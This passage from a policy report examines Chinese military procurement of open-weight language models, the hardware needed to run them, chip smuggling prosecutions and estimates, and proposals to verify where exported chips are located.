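CSET's figure of 9,000 includes any request that may involve AI, including those for drones, virtual reality equipment and data collection. The study gives no totals by category, because many notices are vague or cover several tasks, and it cannot include secret purchases. The notices are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually, so outsiders can't easily check how CSET interpreted them. Much of the list also has little to do with the large language models that need the most computing power. For example, a program that recognises submarines in sonar recordings can be small enough to train on a few chips, which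 export controls are very unlikely to prevent.

### DeepSeek and other commercial models

In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick published examples of requests that name commercial language models, especially those of DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou. Two US House committees, the Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, added more examples in November. The news agency report *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) describes the purchasing notices the committees cited.

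| Date of request | Models named | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | Cyber range in Anhui Province | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis, image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Not given | DeepSeek | Command of a group of unmanned vehicles | McFaul and Bresnick |
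| Not given | DeepSeek | Propaganda and "psychological attack" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |

The cyber range, a network for practising attack and defence, had to offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS reports that a notice of 10 July uses the same two phrases, so it may concern the same project.

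The military can use these models freely because their developers publish the weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. A unit can copy an open-weight model onto a network with no internet connection, as the May 2026 request required, without paying or telling the developer. Zhipu may have a closer relationship with the armed forces. According to IANS, the House committees reported that people associated with a Cyberspace Force bureau had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the two, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

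DeepSeek was well ahead of rival models in PLA procurement in 2025. A Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post in October found a dozen PLA tenders that year indicating use of DeepSeek and only one mentioning Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of documents referring to DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, which builds its systems mainly on Huawei's processors and Ascend chips. McFaul and Bresnick note that DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, so a PLA unit running them on a Huawei server can still depend on American-designed hardware.

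### How few chips a finished model needs

In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for chips to run a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights of such a model take up:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two can hold the weights with 20 gigabytes to spare. The spare memory limits how many people can use the model at once, because the chips must store intermediate results for every token in each conversation. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta, needs about 0.33 megabytes per token, so 20 gigabytes is enough for about 60,000 tokens, or seven conversations of 8,000 tokens each. A standard server with eight H100s has 500 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for about 190 such conversations. Both figures are slightly high because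 other software also needs some memory. A user with less hardware can store the weights at 4 bits each, which shrinks them to 35 gigabytes and fits them on one H100, usually with some loss of quality.

DeepSeek's much larger R1 model has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than one eight-chip H100 server can hold, so two servers would be enough.

Training a model takes far more chips than running it. According to a summary by HSToday, a homeland security news site, a House committee report of April 2025 said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. That figure covers the company's whole operation. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s for the main training run of V3, the model from which it developed R1. Even that is 128 times the sixteen H100s that could run R1 for a military unit. The laboratory is therefore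 an easier target for export controls than the unit.

### Renting chips inside China

In the clearest case of a military buyer renting computing power, the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera, a listed company that resells computing power, a 20-million-yuan ($2.8 million) agreement for GPU time, according to WireScreen. At an illustrative price of 10 yuan per chip-hour, the agreement would buy 2 million chip-hours, or about 230 chips running non-stop for a year. WireScreen does not name the chips in its announcement, so some of the work may run on processors that the United States does not restrict.

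In July 2024, a PLA unit requested 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, according to McFaul and Bresnick. A core hour is one hour's use of one core of an ordinary processor, so the unit wanted the equivalent of about 1,140 cores running for a year, which a few dozen servers could supply. The supplier also had to be able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. McFaul and Bresnick treat this as a request for controlled American hardware, but a supplier could have met the requirement with V100s, which are not restricted. The V100, released in 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5, which puts it below the export control thresholds for AI chips.

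Border controls can't detect military use of rented chips because the chips cross the border only once, long before the military needs them. After that, a military unit sends its data and program to the chips over a Chinese network and gets the results back the same way. The chips don't move or change owner, so customs officers have nothing to inspect and exporters have no reason to ask who the user is. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access concerns data centres abroad, so it doesn't cover rentals inside China. BIS could put a rental company on the Entity List, which would make it harder for the company to buy more chips but wouldn't stop it from running the ones it has.

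Renting out computing power weakens any promise of civilian use, because a cloud company can buy chips in good faith for civilian customers and accept a military job a year later. The main drawback for the PLA is that sensitive data would have to leave its own network, so rented chips are probably most useful to it for unclassified research.

### Does slowing civilian laboratories slow the PLA?

McFaul and Bresnick argue that limits on China's access to American computing power will also hold back its armed forces. Their argument depends on four premises:

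1. Restrictions on American chips slow China's leading AI laboratories.
2. Those laboratories are commercial, and they build China's most capable models.
3. The PLA uses these models.
4. If the models are worse or arrive later, the PLA's capabilities suffer.

There is some evidence that restrictions slow the laboratories. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). However, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, found that China's open approach to AI had let its laboratories work close to the frontier despite significant limits on computing power. The Pentagon also judged that China had narrowed the gap in language models in 2024, when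 the controls were in force all year (DefenseScoop, 2025). The laboratories might have done better with more chips, so their progress does not prove that the controls had no effect.

The least controversial part of the argument is that the best models are commercial. McFaul and Bresnick know of no government model that matches them, and an earlier CSET study found that close to three-quarters of 338 military AI suppliers reported no state ownership. The link to American chips is less certain, because McFaul and Bresnick themselves mention reports that Zhipu trains models on Huawei's chips.

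They go too far when they write that their findings show the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases". Their documents are requests, and Probasco and colleagues had pointed out two months earlier that requests do not show whether the PLA adopted a working system. There is better evidence of use, but it is patchy. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Jamestown Foundation cites a senior engineer at a military aircraft design institute who said his team was using the model. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours, but Reuters could not verify this. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.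 The PLA's suppliers and researchers clearly use these models, but nobody has shown publicly how much they add to its fighting power.

Older AI models are good enough for some PLA work, such as translating documents or drafting medical records. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 80 papers and patents, describes a PLA unit that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, to summarise sensitive military source code. The unit then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and kept that model entirely inside military networks. This technique, called distillation, uses a strong model's answers to train a smaller one. It requires little computing power, and chip controls can't prevent it when the stronger model runs in the United States.

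Experts at a PLA artillery academy have written for colleagues that R1 is too large for small autonomous vehicles, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The CSET researchers also acknowledge obstacles that better models would not remove. The PLA has little combat experience and lacks data such as the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons, they wrote in an article summarised by The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

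Having the newest models matters most in cyber operations, because a defender who gets six more months can repair flaws before an attacker's model finds them. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Zhipu's latest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, about as well as an American model whose developer had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But Zhipu was on the Entity List, so this is also an example of a restricted laboratory catching up quickly.

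Critics can also object that the PLA doesn't need Chinese laboratories, since anyone can download an open-weight model. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, judged it very likely that Chinese military intelligence uses models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the May 2025 request was almost certainly a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained further on R1's answers. If DeepSeek had stopped work entirely, the PLA laboratory would still have had Llama.

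This objection is less convincing when the best open-weight models are Chinese. The House committees concluded that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. If Chinese laboratories released their models six months later, the PLA would have to wait or use a weaker model. Chip controls can cause that delay only before a model is finished, because no one can recall the weights once they are public. The committees also recommended building an American alternative, but the PLA will be able to download that model too if its developers publish the weights.

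## How many chips have been smuggled into China, and how

Restricted Nvidia chips in China were either imported before a ban, licensed by BIS, or smuggled. Smuggling is the hardest to measure because the people involved hide it. The most detailed evidence of how it works comes from American court cases. Estimates of its total size are based on those cases and on journalists' interviews with dealers, plus a large allowance for undetected smuggling.

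Most of the large chip-smuggling cases are still accusations that haven't been proven in court. A grand jury can issue an indictment after hearing only the prosecution's side, if it finds probable cause. A guilty plea is stronger evidence because the defendant admits the crime and is convicted without a trial, but it proves nothing against anyone else.

### The Supermicro case

The biggest prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a Californian company that builds Nvidia's chips into complete machines. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men, but not the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the men's roles. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager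 in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The men allegedly wrote false documents naming Company-1 as the end user, so that the manufacturer's compliance staff would approve the orders.

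The indictment gives two dollar figures that people often confuse. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025. They also say that Company-1 could not have stored or used all the servers it bought and that most of them ended up in China, so the amount they believe the men smuggled is between the two figures. At about $31,000 per chip, the average implied by one outside estimate of the case, $510 million would buy roughly 16,000 chips. That is more than four times as many as NUDT's 474-server cluster holds, if each server has eight.

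The men allegedly deceived inspectors with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real machines. They set some up in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and later reused them for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the copies.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China or what Liaw knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026)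 reports that the court postponed Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after the defence revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro. Chang is a fugitive. Supermicro says the men's actions broke its policies, and it has cut ties with all three.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that replaces the first and adds a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao, a Chinese citizen and fugitive, used his companies to hide orders for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under American investigation. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar, and that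 prosecutors say some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. If prosecutors can prove this, it will be the strongest link so far between a large smuggling operation and the defence industry, though it will not show that a weapons laboratory received the chips.

In late February 2025 the manufacturer's compliance department put a hold on sales to Megaspeed, according to the new indictment, as reported in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and told him by text that the real buyer was Megaspeed. When prosecutors first brought the case in March, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing*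 (2026) that companies could not be left to police themselves. The alleged order through Japan supports that argument, because a hold by junior staff does little if a board member is working around it.

### Other prosecutions

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of EarthMade Computer, a computer dealer near Los Angeles, on charges involving more than $300 million worth of servers (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). According to a summary of the indictment (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026), Lui and others allegedly bought restricted servers between 2023 and 2024, sent them through Malaysia and Singapore with false documents about the end users, and re-exported them to China. EarthMade received more than $176 million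 from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024.

In one alleged deal, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, which is a normal price for a server with eight H100s. If the other servers cost the same and held eight chips each, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips. An FBI official said that Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government. Such a sale would be important evidence about military access, but prosecutors don't need to prove it, because exporting the servers to any buyer in China without a licence is a crime.

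The firmest number comes from a much smaller case, in which the Texas company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Their plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

In Florida, prosecutors accused a group of using falsified paperwork and fake contracts to send Nvidia chips to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The group allegedly exported 400 A100s through Janford Realtor, which did no property business despite its name. In March 2026, prosecutors charged two American citizens and a Chinese national with conspiring to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026). A conspiracy charge does not require that any chips arrived.

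### Epoch AI's list of alleged cases

The most detailed estimate of the total comes from *Diversion and resale*, published on 29 April 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. Its central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This would be about a third of China's computing power. The estimate doesn't include smuggled memory or the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

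Epoch estimated the total in two ways, because every smuggled chip leaves the legitimate supply chain outside China and then reaches a buyer inside it. The first starts from a list of chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or went to China in 2024 and 2025.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | about 111,000 |
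| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| Three smaller cases | 466 | about 147 |
| Epoch's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

The total in H100e is much higher than the number of chips because Epoch thinks half of the Supermicro chips and four-fifths of the Megaspeed chips were B200s. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100 and H200, and Epoch's totals imply that each B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s.

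Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89% of the list, so the result depends heavily on these two cases. The Megaspeed entry is the weaker of the two. It subtracts the roughly 86,000 chips that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites from the 136,000 or more that the company reportedly imported, but chips missing from the count may not be in China. Hao Global's plea agreement covers only 0.6% of the chips on the list.

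Epoch added Megaspeed's and Company-1's chips together because it treated them as different companies. But the December indictment accuses the same men of buying servers for Megaspeed as well, so some chips could have been counted twice, making the total too high. The total could also be too low, because the thousand servers allegedly ordered through Japan could be missing from both entries.

### From the list to a total

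Epoch turned the list into an estimate in three steps:

1. It reduced the list for allegations that are false or exaggerated, assuming that reports are about 80% accurate.
2. It reduced individual cases for chips that may never have reached China. It assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro's servers arrived, and allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did.
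3. It divided the result by the share of smuggling that it thinks police and journalists have detected. Its central value for this share is about 25%.

Because these numbers are uncertain, Epoch repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median result was about 530,000 H100e, and 90% of the results fell between 180,000 and 1.6 million.

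Multiplying 530,000 by 25% gives about 133,000 H100e, which is roughly what remains of the 282,000 after the first two steps. (This is approximate, because the middle results of a simulation don't multiply exactly.) The total then depends mostly on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if 133,000 H100e on the list arrived | Total if all 282,000 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.33 million | 2.82 million |
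| 25% | 532,000 | 1.13 million |
| 80% | 166,000 | 353,000 |

Known cases plausibly account for 10% to 80% of all smuggling, according to Epoch's main text, though one of its notes gives 10% to 60%. If the share is 10%, known cases are a small sample of a much larger trade, while at 80% most smuggling has already led to an indictment or an investigation, and further raids would find little. Epoch says the evidence does not allow a confident choice between the two.

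Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch based its central estimate partly on a reasonable analogy with other crimes, citing detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades, such as drugs, because catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals.

The detection rate is also unlikely to be the same for all smugglers. A scheme that moves billions of dollars' worth of servers involves many more people and documents than the case of the student on Epoch's list with six A100s. If investigators find most of the large schemes and few of the small ones, they could be detecting well over 25% of the chips, because large schemes carry most of them. But one undiscovered scheme as big as the Supermicro case would add more chips to the total than all the small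 cases combined.

The alleged shipments in the Lui case took place in 2023 and 2024, but the case became public five months after Epoch published its list. This shows that the list was incomplete, as Epoch had assumed. But at roughly 8,500 H100e, the case would add only about 3% to the list, so it is weak evidence of whether the true detection rate is 10% or 80%.

### Counting the sellers

Epoch's second estimate is based on sales inside China, where dealers can legally sell restricted chips and therefore advertise them. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells, a method Epoch took from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

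Estimates of the number of sellers come largely from newspaper investigations. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and contacted 25 of them. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One of those 11 sellers said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. For 2024, Epoch assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

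These ranges are so wide that the middle is best found by ratio: 75 is about twice 38 and half of 150. In the same way, the middle of the range for sales is about 1,565 chips a year. The arithmetic for 2024 is then:

75 sellers × 1,565 chips ≈ 117,000 chips

Epoch estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom journalists could find, while end users arrange the rest themselves. Dividing the estimated number of chips handled by those sellers by 0.82 gives a total of about 143,000. A full simulation produces a higher average, because a few very large dealers can handle more chips than dozens of small ones.

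For 2025, Epoch widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers because there was less press reporting on how many there were. It also allowed for much larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the American government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20. The Financial Times had reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. Epoch's estimate for both years together was about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

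The H20 episode shows how a tighter rule can encourage smuggling. Epoch calculates that China legally imported about 220,000 H100e of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban, or very roughly 15,000 a month. The Financial Times found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips during the ban, which Epoch converts to about 44,000 H100e, also roughly 15,000 a month. Some of this smuggling would have happened anyway, and the H20 is better at running models than its arithmetic speed implies, so smuggling probably did not fully make up for the loss of H20s. But demand for smuggled chips seems to have fallen when Washington lifted the ban in July, which suggests some buyers had turned to smugglers because they could no longer buy H20s.

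Smuggling also makes chips more expensive. Epoch says buyers may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case on its list, servers that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million, a markup of about 106%. In another, the price rose from $180 million to $230 million, a markup of about 28%. The extra money went to smugglers. A laboratory with a fixed budget can buy about half as many chips if the price doubles, so the controls can limit its computing power even when every shipment gets through.

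### Combining the two estimates

Epoch's final figure of 660,000 is an average of the two simulations, with more weight on the list of cases. It is still closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 because both simulations have a long tail of very high values, and averaging two such estimates raises the middle value. For example, if each estimate were equally likely to be 400, 600 or 1,100, its middle value would be 600, but the middle value of the averages across the nine equally likely pairs would be 750.

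A different method treats the two results as separate measurements of the same number and looks for the values that fit both. With Epoch's intervals, it gives about 600,000. The difference is small compared with the overall uncertainty, but it is a good reason not to treat 660,000 as a precise count.

Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, on the assumption that errors in one tend to cancel errors in the other. This is only partly justified, because the estimates share some evidence. Five of the listed cases also appear in the resale evidence. Supermicro's servers were popular with the dealers the Financial Times investigated, and some of those may be the same servers as in the indictment. The true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

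### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote the CNAS study, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, took their 2024 figure as a starting point and projected the trade through 2025. Epoch compares the three estimates in H100e:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% interval for both years |
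|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | from CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.59 million |

The estimates are closer when measured in number of chips. ChinaTalk estimates 378,000 over both years and Epoch 466,000. Much of the remaining gap comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch thinks about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67%. Epoch also thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwell chips. It bases the 2025 figure on the Supermicro indictment, which describes shipments of B200s from April 2025, and on the Financial Times' finding that the B200 was the chip most in demand and easiest to find.

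The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, Epoch used the CNAS method and some of its numbers for its resale estimate, and Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria all commented on Epoch's draft. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the error would affect all three estimates.

### Evidence from customs and network data

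Customs statistics provide evidence about smuggling that doesn't depend on prosecutors or dealers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap. Smugglers have to deceive officials in the country the servers are leaving, but have much less reason to deceive Chinese customs, because China doesn't enforce American export controls.

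If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers at about $31,000 per chip, it would represent around 100,000 chips, a little over a fifth of Epoch's count. Part of the gap can be explained without smuggling, because countries often record the same trade differently, especially when goods pass through a free-trade zone or a third country, and the category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. The data are consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, but they can't confirm Epoch's total and don't cover other routes.

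C4ADS, the non-profit that also searched university purchasing records, has identified 50 suspect shipments. The number of shipments is a poor guide to the number of chips, because 50 shipments would contain 400 chips if each held one eight-chip server, but 40,000 if each held a hundred. Such records are useful because they give investigators particular companies and dates to follow up.

In October 2026 Nvidia's B300 turned up in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier. This is harder to explain innocently than an old A100, which could be stock left over from before the controls. The B300 came out long after the controls began, and Washington has never allowed its sale to China. However, the chips may be outside China, because China Telecom also runs networks in other countries and a network address does not always show where a machine is. The sighting also does not show how many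 B300s the carrier has.

### What Nvidia says

Nvidia long maintained that smuggling was negligible. It argued that building a data centre from smuggled parts made no technical or economic sense, because it does not service or support them. The argument has some merit for large clusters, which need constant maintenance. But Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, so buyers had at least a partial substitute for Nvidia's support.

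Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled." This was a change in his position, and NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes it as his first public acknowledgement that smugglers had taken the company's chips into China. Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into servers and sell these to data centres and cloud companies. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

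Nvidia has more information than this defence implies, although the supply chain does limit what it can see. It inspects some of its customers' sites, and it counted Megaspeed's chips that way. Epoch AI's list of smuggled chips includes a $120 million order by the broker known as William. According to Epoch, the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia's staff, who were meant to check that the equipment was properly installed.

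Epoch's central estimate is that smuggled chips account for about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so losing all of those sales would have little effect on Nvidia. The same chips would make up about a third of China's computing power, which is the more relevant share for judging the export controls.

### Why detection comes late

The alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne, and prosecutors announced charges about 29 months later, in March 2026. In the Lui case, about two years passed between the last alleged shipments and the arrest. By the time charges are public, the chips have been in use in China for a year or more, and American courts can't recover them.

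In fiscal year 2025, BIS had a budget of $191 million and fewer than 600 staff to cover every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to missile parts. A single export control officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region most known smuggling routes passed through. Congress raised the budget to $235 million for 2026, still less than a tenth of what Company-1 allegedly spent on servers.

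The design of the controls is also a problem. The licence requirement applies to a chip wherever it goes, but routine checks mostly stop at the sale, and nobody has a general duty to report where the chip is afterwards. BIS can ask to inspect it, but needs the cooperation of the customer and often of a foreign government. The customer usually has some warning.

The dummy servers in the Supermicro case had the right boxes, labels and serial numbers, so they would have fooled an inspector who only counted machines. Switching on ten servers chosen at random would have been much more likely to expose them. If half of a customer's servers are fakes, the probability that all ten work is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If only a tenth are fakes, ten checks find at least one fake 65% of the time, and thirty checks do so 96% of the time. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of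 the data centre, so a small team could inspect a large site as long as it can choose the servers itself.

Hiring more inspectors would cost little compared with the value of the trade they are trying to stop. At a generous guess of $500,000 a year for each officer abroad, ten more would cost $5 million a year, or 1% of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in three weeks of 2025.

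### Verifying where chips are

Another proposal is to make the chips themselves provide evidence of their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require this for controlled chips that leave the United States. The method that experts discuss most uses the time a signal takes to travel:

1. Each chip contains a secret key that only it can use.
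2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. It can't be in China, which is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore at its nearest point. Over optical fibre, where signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, a reply from Guangzhou would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, and a dummy server can't sign one.

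The method is too coarse to work near a border unless a trusted server is very close by. A data centre in northern Vietnam and one across the border in southern China could have almost the same reply times to a server in Singapore. The method also depends on the key staying secret. Someone who extracted the key from a smuggled chip could use a computer in Malaysia to reply in the chip's place, although doing this for thousands of chips would be difficult.

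The more serious limitation is that a smuggler can disconnect the chips. A chip that stops reporting may have been smuggled, but chips also go silent during repairs, power cuts and moves. If a million exported chips had to report and 1% were silent for innocent reasons at any moment, BIS would have to investigate those 10,000 chips, or about 1,250 eight-chip servers, as well as any smuggled ones. The system would be more useful for detecting large losses. Sixteen thousand chips from one customer going silent within three weeks would have been hard to miss, and investigators might have learned of the alleged Supermicro shipments within weeks.

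A stricter version would make chips stop working unless they reported regularly. That would make smuggled chips far less valuable, but a software fault or cyberattack could also shut down legitimate data centres. Nvidia opposes such a "kill switch" and says it would create a weakness that hackers could exploit. In late 2025 the company developed software that lets data-centre operators track where their chips are, but installing it is optional and smugglers would not do so.

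Tracking chips could also make foreign buyers trust them less. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a suspicion that American proposals for tracking chips had helped to raise. Distrust could reduce sales of chips that Washington wants Chinese companies to buy instead of Huawei's, and sales to customers in other countries who don't want the American government to know where their computers are. Chinese distrust wouldn't matter for chips that Nvidia may not sell to China anyway.

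Location checks would also not work on chips already in China unless their owners installed new software, which they have no reason to do. The checks show only where a chip is, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a company in Beijing were using it over the internet.

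## Megaspeed and Chinese use of data centres abroad

Until November 2026, a company in Beijing that rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia over the internet usually broke no American rule. US export controls covered where a chip went and who received it, and a customer who rents computing time receives only the results, not the chip. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, told Congress that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

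Providers still could not knowingly help a customer develop weapons of mass destruction or do military intelligence work, and Treasury sanctions could bar them from dealing with a customer at all. Neither limit affects an ordinary commercial laboratory that wants to train a language model. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025 but never enforced, went a little further. It told companies to treat some requests to rent computing power for training as a "red flag" that called for further checks, depending on where the customer had its headquarters.

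| Transaction | Licence needed before 19 November 2026? | Needed since then? |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping an H100 to China | Yes | Yes |
| Selling it to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes, since November 2023 | Yes |
| Selling it to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | Generally no | Yes |
| Renting large numbers of H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company | Generally no | Yes |
| Selling it to a Chinese-owned company in the United States, for use there | No | No |

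### Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, to a different section of the regulations. In May 2025, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too, because it was now among the provisions that BIS had said it would not enforce.

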